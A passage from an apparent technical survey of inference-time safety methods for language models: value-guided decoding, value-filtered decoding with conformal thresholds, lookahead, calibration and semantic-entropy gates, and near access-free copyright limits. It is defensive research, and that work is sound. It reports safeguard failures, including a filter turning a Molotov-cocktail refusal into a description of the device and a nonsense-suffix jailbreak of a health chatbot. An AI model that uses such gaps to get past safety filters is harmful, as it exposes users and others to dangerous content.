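where V(token) is the value after adding that token and λ sets how much safety matters relative to closeness. (Mudgal and colleagues subtract the current value from the first term, but this is the same for every q and doesn't affect the solution.)

The best q follows in a few steps. Writing out the KL divergence and combining the two sums gives

J(q) = −Σ q ln[q / (P exp(λV))].

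The expression P exp(λV) isn't a probability distribution until its entries sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a distribution q*, and the objective becomes

J(q) = ln Z − KL(q ‖ q*).

Z doesn't depend on q, so J is highest when the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero. The unique best choice is therefore q = q*, or

new P(token) = P(token) × exp(λV) / Z.

This is the same as adding λV to each logit. If values lie between 0 and 1, the odds between two tokens can change by a factor of at most e^λ, which is about 7.4 for λ = 2. Unlike in FUDGE, a token that is certain to lead to a harmful answer keeps some of its probability.

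The exponential rule is optimal for a single token, assuming that the original model writes everything after it. In practice, the steering continues for later tokens, and Mudgal and colleagues point out that their token-level problem is more restrictive than the one that training methods solve for whole answers. The best trade-off over whole answers comes from multiplying the probability of every safe answer by e^λ and then rescaling, which gives next-token weights of P × [1 + (e^λ − 1)V].

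The two solutions diverge as λ grows. The table uses the two tokens from the example above.

| Rule | Token with V = 0.5 | Token with V = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| FUDGE, P × V | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Exponential rule, λ = 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Exponential rule, λ = 10 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Best for whole answers, λ = 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Best for whole answers, λ = 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

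When λ is large, the whole-answer solution approaches FUDGE's formula, which keeps the original model's safe answers in their original proportions. But the exponential rule puts nearly all the probability on the token with the highest value, even though half of the answers that begin with the other token would be safe.

Mudgal and colleagues learn the value function in two ways. One is to sample many answers from the original model and train a small model to predict the final score from every partial answer, as in FUDGE. The other uses the averaging property, training the small model so that its estimate for a partial answer matches the average of its estimates one token later. This second method can use answers from other sources. Their scores were log-probabilities from a classifier of helpfulness and harmlessness, so their V was an expected score instead of a probability, but the derivation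 is the same.

They also tried scoring blocks of text. The model writes several continuations of a fixed length, the software keeps the one with the highest value, and the process repeats. This scored as well as the common method of writing several full answers and keeping the best, but used up to ten times fewer candidates. It also suits streaming, because the user waits for only one block at a time.

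### Adding the score and picking the maximum

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) proposed a way to choose each token without a random draw. At each step, a reward model trained on human preferences scores the text with each of the most probable tokens added. The method multiplies this reward by a weight w, adds the language model's own score for the token, and picks the token with the highest total.

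The effect of adding the reward depends on whether the model's own score is a logit or a probability. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which reran ARGS for comparison with 25 candidates and w between 0.5 and 1, adds the reward to the logits. The token with the highest total is then the most likely one under the exponential rule with λ = w. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGS as adding the reward to the probability, which behaves differently.

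Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and a value of 0.5, and another has a probability of 0.001 and a value of 1. With w = 2, adding the weighted values to the probabilities gives totals of 1.9 and 2.001, so the method picks the very unlikely token. Adding them to the logits strongly favors the likely token, because its log-probability is 6.8 higher, while the other token's weighted value is only 1 higher. Adding to the probabilities can therefore produce odd text when the value of an improbable token is a little too high.

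Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. GPT-4 rated ARGS's answers better or tied in 64.33% of comparisons. This figure includes ties, so it doesn't show how often ARGS was better. Neither result measures safety separately.

CARDS, a 2025 method, accepts or rejects random draws. Einbinder and colleagues tested a token-level version, which draws a token from the original model and always accepts it if its value V reaches a target. Otherwise, it accepts the token with probability exp[(V − target)/β]. They set β to 0.1, so a token whose value is 0.1 below the target has a 37% chance of acceptance. The target starts a little above the value of the prompt and rises steadily as the answer gets longer.

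### Value-filtered decoding

All these rules change the probabilities even when the original model would have answered safely. Einbinder and colleagues wanted to leave such answers alone as far as possible. Their method, value-filtered decoding, bans every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the others:

new P(token) = P(token) / Z if V ≥ c, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. Of all the distributions that avoid the banned tokens, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original. In the two-token example, a threshold of 0.4 changes nothing, while a threshold of 0.6 removes the first token entirely.

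The software doesn't need to score the whole vocabulary. It works as follows:

1. Draw one token from the original model and estimate the value of the answer with that token added.
2. If the value is at least c, keep the token and move on.
3. If not, draw more candidates, up to 40 in total in the main experiments, and keep the first that passes.
4. If none passes, use the candidate with the highest value.

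Steps 1 to 3 are rejection sampling and give exactly the distribution in the formula. Step 4 is a fallback that can accept a token below the threshold. With the true value function, an answer above c always has at least one acceptable next token, but that token may be too rare to appear in 40 draws. On the datasets tested, at most about 10% of answers needed the fallback, except at the most aggressive setting on one dataset, where roughly 70% did.

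If the values are exact and some token always passes, the filter can't make the average answer less safe. Einbinder and colleagues also prove a limit on how many safe answers it disturbs, meaning answers that would have ended safely but whose value drops below c along the way. The share of safe answers disturbed is at most

c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p,

where p is the original model's chance of answering the prompt safely, and the average is over prompts that received safe answers.

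For c = 0.2 and p = 0.84, this is 0.25 × 0.16/0.84, or about 4.8%. Suppose the original model writes 10,000 answers, of which 8,400 are safe and 1,600 are unsafe. When an answer's value first drops below 0.2, its chance of ending safely is less than one in five, so the answers that reach this point include at least four unsafe ones for every safe one. With only 1,600 unsafe answers in total, at most 400 safe ones can reach it, which is 4.8% of the 8,400. The published proof reaches the same limit with Ville's inequality, which bounds the chance that a quantity with a constant average ever becomes large.

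The same count works for a mixture of prompts. Prompts with more safe answers carry more weight in the average, so the average equals the overall ratio of unsafe to safe answers. The limit rises quickly with the threshold c. When 84% of answers are safe, the limit is 19% for c = 0.5, 76% for c = 0.8 and 100% for c = 0.84.

### What happens when the values are estimates

Nobody can compute the true value function, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate it with a probe, a small network that reads the model's hidden state. They trained it on 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 answers per prompt. The counting argument doesn't hold for an estimate. For example, if the probe gives a value of 0.15 to partial answers that end safely 60% of the time, most of the answers it disturbs will be safe, and the limit no longer applies.

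The probe distinguished safe from unsafe answers well, but its estimates differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the position in the answer.

To restore control over how often the filter disturbs safe answers, Einbinder and colleagues use conformal risk control, a general technique for setting a threshold from held-out examples. They let the original model answer new prompts, keep the safe answers and record the lowest estimated value that each one reaches. The filter would have disturbed an answer exactly when this minimum is below c. They can then choose the highest c at which the filter disturbs no more than a target share, α, of safe answers, with a small correction for the limited sample.

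Suppose 860 of 1,000 held-out answers are safe and α is 0.05. The correction sets c to the 43rd-lowest of the 860 minimums, leaving 42 below it. On average, the filter will disturb at most 5% of new safe answers, provided that they come from the same source as the held-out ones. This guarantee holds for any probe, even a useless one, but a poor probe needs a lower threshold to stay within the limit, so the filter stops fewer harmful answers.

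The guarantee limits only how often safe answers are disturbed, not how many harmful answers get through. It also depends on the prompts in use being similar to those used to set the threshold. If the threshold was set on everyday prompts, a service for security researchers, whose legitimate questions often resemble attacks, could see far more interventions than expected. In the experiments, both sets of prompts came from the same source, and the measured rate stayed close to α.

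### How much safer the answers were

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method with three small open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) on three public datasets that include many harmful requests. The table shows the share of answers judged harmless in their comparison with Controlled Decoding, the α they chose, and the share of answers the filter left unchanged.

| Dataset | Original model | Value filter | Controlled Decoding | α | Unchanged by the filter |
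|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.905 | 0.45 | 44% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.85 | 12% |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.65 | 31% |

The filter removed more than half of the unsafe answers on HH-RLHF, almost three-quarters on PKU-SafeRLHF and just under half on BeaverTails. Its lead over Controlled Decoding is clear only on PKU-SafeRLHF. On the other two, the lead is 0.03 and 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.02 for each figure.

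The comparison also used a very weak version of Controlled Decoding. Einbinder and colleagues set λ to 0.2 so that the two methods would constrain the average value similarly, but this setting can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%. When they varied the settings of all the methods, the filter's answers stayed closer to the original model's than the other methods' answers did. For a given level of safety, the filter's helpfulness was similar or sometimes better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

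These gains required high values of α, which allow the filter to disturb a large share of safe answers. Results on HH-RLHF show the trade-off:

| α | Harmless | Helpful | Unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 83% | 69 |
| 0.25 | 0.895 | 0.475 | 64% | 65 |
| 0.45 | 0.935 | 0.45 | 44% | 62 |
| 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 31% | 57 |
| 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 13% | 45 |

At α = 0.05, harmlessness was no better than the original model's 0.84, and on BeaverTails it was 0.865 compared with 0.86. A developer who wants to disturb no more than one safe answer in 20 therefore gets almost no protection from this probe. Helpfulness fell at higher settings, but part of that drop is presumably intended, because the judge was told to count an answer as helpful if it complied with a harmful request.

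The same model, Llama 3.1 8B, labeled the probe's training data and judged the final answers. The filter therefore selects tokens that lead to answers this model would label safe, including any harmful ones it tends to miss. Einbinder and colleagues labeled 280 examples themselves, and their labels matched the judge's on 91.4% after they adjusted its instructions to improve agreement. The whole gain is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of using the same model for both jobs, but it might be smaller with a different judge.

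When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the original model began with a disclaimer and then gave advice on planning a theft. The filtered answer had the same opening but went on to discuss jewelry appraisal. In another case, the original model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, but the filter redrew a token partway through the refusal, and the new continuation began to describe the device. This can happen because the filter guarantees only a minimum chance of a safe ending, and only if the estimates are right.

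Einbinder and colleagues also argue that a hard threshold handles estimation errors better. An error affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold, whereas every error changes the probabilities under the exponential rule. They show that this advantage shrinks or reverses if many tokens have values close to c. When they added random noise to the estimates, the filter did better than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, including those without added noise. These results give little evidence about the exponential rule at higher strengths, because with λ = 0.2 even an error of 0.3 changes a token's relative weight by only about 6%.

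### The cost of looking ahead

The most direct way to estimate where an answer is heading is to write the next part of it. *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2024) measured how much computation it takes to do this for every token. The software takes the most probable candidates, has the model continue each one for a fixed number of tokens, scores the continuations with a reward model and keeps the candidate with the best score. With k candidates and d tokens of lookahead, the model writes k × d extra tokens for each token it keeps.

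Across two tasks, this took 8.6 to 15.4 times as much computation as greedy decoding. Nakshatri and colleagues reduced the computation by using a much smaller model to draft the continuations. The large model checks each draft in one pass, and when tokens pass both this check and the reward model's, the software keeps them all at once. The table shows results for prompts from HH-RLHF, with computation relative to greedy decoding in parentheses.

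| Model | Harmless, greedy decoding | Harmless, full lookahead | Harmless, drafted lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 80.3% | 91.8% (14.7×) | 87.9% (1.2×) |
| Bloomz 7.1B | 72.1% | 87.6% (14.0×) | 82.2% (4.1×) |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 91.8% | 97.2% (15.4×) | 95.7% (2.5×) |

Drafting kept between about 65% and 72% of the improvement with a fraction of the computation, as estimated from the number of model calls. The estimate leaves out the reward model, whose computation Nakshatri and colleagues considered negligible. A separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, classified the answers, so this evidence avoids the problem of using the same model to provide the training signal and evaluate the results. All three models are old and small by current standards.

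A learned value function makes it possible to judge a token without generating continuations. In value-filtered decoding, the model must process each accepted token anyway to produce the next one, so the only extra work is running the probe. The work increases when the filter rejects tokens, which is why the speed on HH-RLHF fell from 69 to 45 tokens per second as α increased.

Another option is to look ahead with a simpler model. A hidden Markov model describes text as a chain of hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next word and the next state. It produces poor text, but a program can sum over all its possible continuations exactly and store most of the results in advance. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model to read the text so far and a hidden Markov model to predict what follows.

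A plain hidden Markov model uses context poorly. It made nearly identical predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one". Adding the language model's hidden state as input made words such as "season" and "game" more likely in the coach sentence.

On GPT-2 Large, the method lowered a toxicity score from 0.254 to 0.015, raised perplexity from 25.6 to 29.8, and slowed decoding by only 14%. Yidou-Weng and colleagues call the score average toxicity, but their entries for GeDi and PPLM, 0.217 and 0.518, are identical to the toxicity probabilities that Liu and colleagues published in 2021, so the score is probably the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The unsteered model's 0.254 is about half the value Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-2 Large, so the set-ups must have differed, and comparisons with the older methods are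 unreliable. A plain hidden Markov model reached 0.016 in the same test, which suggests that looking ahead accounts for most of the reduction and the better use of context adds very little.

The overhead may be larger in other systems. Dang and colleagues used hidden Markov models to make Llama 3.1 8B follow the format of function calls, and decoding took 3.1 times as long as normal with 1,024 hidden states and 10.2 times as long with 16,384. The exact sums also work only for simple definitions of harm. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used a toxicity classifier that combines separate contributions from individual tokens, so, much like a word list, it has trouble with sentences that are threatening only as a whole.

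## Holding back answers the model is unsure of (from 2022)

False statements, such as an invented court case or drug dose, have no typical vocabulary, and nobody can label every answer in advance. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's own probabilities can show which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If they can, a gate can hold those answers back. This gate would check only for errors, so accurate instructions for making a poison could pass it easily.

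### Scores for a single answer

The score that takes the least compute reuses the token probabilities the model calculated while writing the answer. Researchers usually average the log-probabilities to adjust for length, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or 1 divided by the perplexity. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.62 and the ordinary average is 0.70, so the one low-probability token lowers the geometric mean more.

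Entropy measures how widely a next-token distribution spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p ln p.

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For the toy vocabulary of "Sure", "Sorry" and "Maybe", with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is 0.83. The maximum for three tokens is 1.10.

Both scores confuse doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers.

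Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by asking the model about its own answer. The prompt repeats the question, gives the proposed answer and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The score is

P(True) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)].

If "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" has 0.2, P(True) is 0.75.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, math problems and programming. Answers to which their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than its answers overall. But the scores were usually close to 0.5 when the prompt contained no solved examples. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was true helped with short answers, but less with long ones.

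P(True) requires the model to process some text again. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) cut this extra processing by 88% in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* by adding the true-or-false question directly after the original answer. The scores were about as well calibrated as with a fresh prompt.

### Calibration and thresholds

Scores are calibrated if answers scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. Suppose a model scores 100 answers at 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The 0.6 scores are accurate, but the 0.9 scores are 0.2 too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group, and is 0.10 in this example.

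A score can be calibrated and still be useless for choosing which answers to withhold. If all 200 answers had a score of 0.65, the ECE would be zero because 130 of them are correct, but a gate would have no basis for withholding one answer rather than another. AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers, as the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example with two groups, the AUROC is only 0.55.

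Calibration matters when a developer chooses a threshold. Suppose that showing a correct answer is worth 1, showing a wrong one costs c, and withholding an answer is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the answer is correct, showing it is worthwhile when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c).

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold for showing an answer is 0.9. But if answers with a score of 0.9 are correct only 70% of the time, showing one has an average value of 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2.

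A higher threshold usually makes the displayed answers more accurate but lowers coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. For example, out of 1,000 answers, 95% of the 400 with high scores might be correct, compared with 80% of the 300 with medium scores and 40% of the 300 with low scores.

| Answers shown | Coverage | Accuracy | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 74% | 0 |
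| High and medium scores | 70% | 89% | 120 |
| High scores only | 40% | 95% | 360 |

When the model is unsure of an answer, the system can reply "I don't know" (abstention), show the answer with a warning, search for sources and try again, or pass the question to a person or a stronger model.

A score based on the question alone lets the system abstain before it generates any tokens. Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to predict P(IK), the probability of answering a question correctly, using 30 sampled answers per trivia question as training data. The AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.61 on a task where the model supplies the missing last word of a passage, and the predicted probabilities on that task were far too low. Adding that task and others to the training data raised its AUROC to 0.85.

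Recalibration fits a curve that maps raw scores to observed frequencies of correct answers. Ma and colleagues found that 50 labeled examples were often enough for a large improvement. Full recalibration reduced the ECE from 0.62 to 0.06 for the answer tokens of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM-Hard, a set of math problems with awkward numbers. But applying the GSM-Hard curve to an easier set, GSM8K, raised its ECE by 0.19. As with conformal risk control, the calibration examples have to resemble the questions users will ask.

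### What preference training does to the scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after preference training on multiple-choice questions. Before training, the probabilities of the answer letters closely matched how often those answers were correct. Afterwards, the match was significantly worse. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same problem a year earlier and largely fixed it on three tests by setting the temperature to 2.5. With two options, this turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86.

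Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pretraining favors calibration. Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but the first is correct only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696.

Changing the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the loss to 0.673, so pretraining pushes the model toward the correct frequencies. If training instead gives 1 point for each correct answer, a model that samples from the original probabilities scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 on average, while one that always gives the first answer scores 0.6. This reward therefore pushes the model toward giving the first answer a probability of 1, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

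Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation in more than 650 experiments on models with up to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretrained models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, calibration remained fairly good after supervised instruction tuning but became much worse after preference training.

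*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also finds this problem in newer models. It compares six pairs of models and finds that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but also raised expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 13.1 points. Using the chat format added another 2.7 points to the ECE.

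Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave 22,267 factual questions to the pretrained and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted the wrong answers whose token probabilities had a geometric mean of at least 0.95. The pretrained versions each gave 38 to 104 such answers, and the tuned versions each gave 560 to 2,061, which was 10 to 35 times as many.

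These ratios overstate the effect on a gate, because two to four times as many answers reached 0.95 after tuning. The share of answers above the threshold that were wrong rose from 3–4% to 11–26%. Part of this rise is because the tuned models gave more wrong answers overall. Even so, a threshold that worked well on a pretrained model would let through far more errors on its tuned version. The chat format isn't the only cause, because in a separate test of three pairs, tuned models given the same plain prompts as the pretrained ones still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

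*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 20 open models on science and math questions, using 685,000 responses. In most model families, instruction tuning concentrated nearly all the probability on one answer letter, whether or not it was correct. P(True) had the same problem and showed no meaningful relationship with correctness. The encouraging results from 2022 therefore don't carry over to these tuned models.

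### Models that reason at length

Reasoning models write out a long solution before they answer. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite answer, taken from another example, flipped the final answer to match. The probability of the answer token therefore seems to show how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, and wrong reasoning can point to one very clearly.

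The results of Ma and colleagues fit this explanation. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3 8B solved 81% of the GSM-Hard problems, and its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.19. This equals the error rate, which is what would happen if nearly every answer had a score of 1. Averaging the token probabilities over the whole solution lowered the ECE to 0.14. This average was better calibrated than the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, because token probabilities tended to rise over the course of correct solutions and fall over the course of wrong ones. But the gain was often small on difficult problems. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which solved 32% of GSM-Hard, the ECE fell only from 0.64 to 0.59.

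Recalibration reduces these errors, but if a score is nearly constant, recalibration may only move it from about 1 to the average accuracy. Müller and colleagues warn that no later adjustment can recover a ranking that is missing from the scores. Ma and colleagues report a low ECE after recalibration, which is consistent with this warning because a constant score can also have an ECE of zero.

Some reasoning models still give useful answer probabilities. Müller and colleagues found that the probabilities of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral collapsed onto one option, while those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 remained more spread out and were often at least as well calibrated as those of pretrained models. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options before arriving at one. Differences in training are a plausible cause, but the developers don't disclose enough to test this.

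Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the average correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for other models. Overconfidence still grew as tasks got harder.

The probabilities of the digits contain more detail than the number the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that reads the distribution over the first digit after "0." and averages the midpoints of the digits' ranges, weighted by probability. If 9 has a probability of 0.6 and 7 has 0.4, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. Training the model to report better-calibrated confidence raised the AUROC of this score from 0.84 to 0.88 on familiar types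 of questions. Another training method, *CALIBER* (2026), has the model estimate two things. Before reasoning, it estimates whether it can solve the problem, and after reasoning, whether its answer is correct.

### Semantic entropy

Sampling several answers can reveal doubt that doesn't show in any one of them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a study in *Nature*, measured how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. Their method has four steps:

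1. Sample several answers to the same question and record their probabilities, adjusted for length.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other. A language model makes this judgment.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of these totals, −Σ P(group) ln P(group).

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model gives five answers:

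| Answer | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.10 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 0.15 | Sydney |
| It's Sydney | 0.05 | Sydney |

The totals are 0.60 and 0.20, or 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling. The semantic entropy is −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.56. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.46. If all five answers meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero, but the entropy of the wordings would still be 1.46.

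If the probabilities aren't available, the software can use each group's share of the answers instead. For example, shares of 3/5 and 2/5 give an entropy of 0.67. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version worked about as well.

The experiments used six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of 400 test questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and math. Each model answered every question ten times so that the entropy could be estimated. The average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for ordinary entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. If one wrong and one correct answer were picked at random, the wrong one would have the lower semantic entropy about a fifth of the time.

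Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ simply by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, they generated questions that it would answer, then sampled three new answers to each question. Semantic entropy again did better overall than P(True), although P(True) did slightly better once the gate had rejected more than 20% of the claims.

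The method can group answers incorrectly. In one example, it put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. The sampling also takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a statistical estimate of semantic entropy that takes less compute.

Müller and colleagues also found that agreement among ten sampled answers remained well calibrated in long scientific reasoning, where P(True) and other scores for single answers failed. The model may sound certain each time it answers but reach different conclusions, and only repeated sampling can show this.

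### Confident, repeated mistakes

Sampling can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and say that it doesn't address misconceptions learned in training. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), models gave some false answers to questions they could answer correctly, and 10% to 40% of these false answers had certainty above the best threshold. *HACK* (2025) found a similar range, 9% to 43%, across several measures of certainty.

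When Huang and colleagues resampled the confident errors of tuned models ten times, the models repeated the same false name or fact in 68.4% of cases. They report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on pretrained models but only 0.51 on tuned ones. The 0.51 is hard to reconcile with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues measured on chat models. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues describe resampling only confident errors, which leaves out most cases in which the samples would disagree. They also used a lower temperature, which makes samples more alike.

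*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested agreement between sampled answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The table shows the results when a gate accepts the majority answer only if at least 80% of the samples agree.

| Model | Errors without a gate | Questions that pass | Errors among these |
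|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

For the full GPT-4.1, the gate withholds almost a quarter of the answers and lowers the error rate by only 4 percentage points. These models date from 2025, but in an exploratory check on newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.7, agreement was also often high when answers were wrong.

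The method of answering probably explains part of the apparent contradiction between this result and that of Müller and colleagues, who also used GPQA questions. They had their models reason about each option separately, whereas Ding did not ask the full GPT-4.1 for written reasoning, and the gate worked much better with written reasoning. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions.

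One response is to consult a different model. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model reads the answer and computes its perplexity. High perplexity suggests an error, and the system can send the question to a stronger model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that even in the 5% of cases where a model's own samples showed the least uncertainty, disagreement with other models was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. But different models can make the same mistakes. Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

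Huang and colleagues tested five defenses that change the prompt or decoding method, including self-correction and an entropy threshold. These removed at most about 8% of confident errors when they had to preserve at least 97% of correct answers, so Huang and colleagues changed the preference training instead. The standard method they used keeps widening the gap between the scores of accepted and rejected answers, and they limited how far that gap could grow. On Mistral 7B, this produced up to 35.3% (850) fewer confident errors than standard preference training, but a threshold of 0.95 would still let through more than 1,500.

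## Estimating and limiting the probability of a forbidden answer (from 2023)

The gates described so far make bad answers rarer on average, but they set no upper limit on the chance that an attacker's prompt will produce one. The guarantee for value-filtered decoding covers only how often the filter disturbs safe answers. From 2023 on, researchers derived upper limits on the chance of a bad answer by comparing the probabilities that different models assign to the same answer, an idea that came from work on copyright.

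### Comparing a model with one that never saw the text

In US law, copying requires access to the original. Two poets who independently write the same poem don't infringe each other's copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this principle into a condition on probabilities. For each protected text, they imagine a "safe" model whose training data didn't include it. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected text, prompt x and answer y,

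p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe(y | x).

Summing over all answers that count as copies gives the same limit for the probability of producing any copy. If the safe model has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of producing a copy by chance and k is 10, the probability under p is at most about 10⁻²⁷.

One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, so that each protected text is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any protected text, at least one of the models, q₁ and q₂, is then safe. The combined model uses the smaller of their two probabilities:

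p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z,

where Z is the sum of the smaller probabilities over all answers. Because the numerator never exceeds either model's probability, the condition holds with k = log₂(1/Z). Suppose each model recites a different memorized text half the time, and the two are otherwise identical. The smaller probability of each memorized text is zero, so the combined model never recites either. Z is 0.5, so k is 1.

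Nobody can compute this minimum for every possible long answer, so Vyas and colleagues also propose a gate. The gate draws an answer from any model p, accepts it if log₂[p(y | x)/q(y | x)] is at most k for every safe model q, and otherwise draws again. If it accepts a share ν of the draws, its output is near access-free with a limit of k + log₂(1/ν).

The researchers tested the gate on an image generator after adding many copies of two pictures to its training data. A threshold of 500 rejected 3.5% of the generated images, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. They estimate that a model that had never seen a particular picture would produce it with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so even a limit of 2⁵⁰¹ times that probability is very small.

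The text experiments applied the minimum rule one token at a time to small language models. With 350 million parameters per model, the average k per token was 7% of the average entropy, and the combined model predicted text slightly better than the originals. If every token were average, a passage with a log-probability of −100 under the safe model would have a log-probability of at most −93 under the combined model, but this is only a rough guide because real tokens vary.

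The guarantee does not rule out all copying. The safe model also reads the prompt, so if a user pastes in a protected text and asks for it back, both models will comply. Vyas and colleagues consider this acceptable. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying. The definition gives no guarantee against a single prompt derived from a work's unprotected ideas, or against many prompts, because the factors allowed for each prompt multiply. With k = 10, ten prompts in a row allow a total factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

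### A limit that holds for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, adapted the gate to keep a chatbot on its subject. In their example, a health chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud until the user adds a string of nonsense characters to the request. Their method, VALID, uses a capable main model L and a small guide model G, trained from scratch on text about the permitted subject. The guide reads the answer but not the prompt. For a prompt x, VALID works as follows:

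1. Draw an answer y, with N tokens, from the main model.
2. Compute its probability under each model, L(y | x) and G(y).
3. Show the answer if log₂[L(y | x)/G(y)] ≤ kN, which means that the log-ratio per token is at most k.
4. Otherwise draw again, and abstain after T failures.

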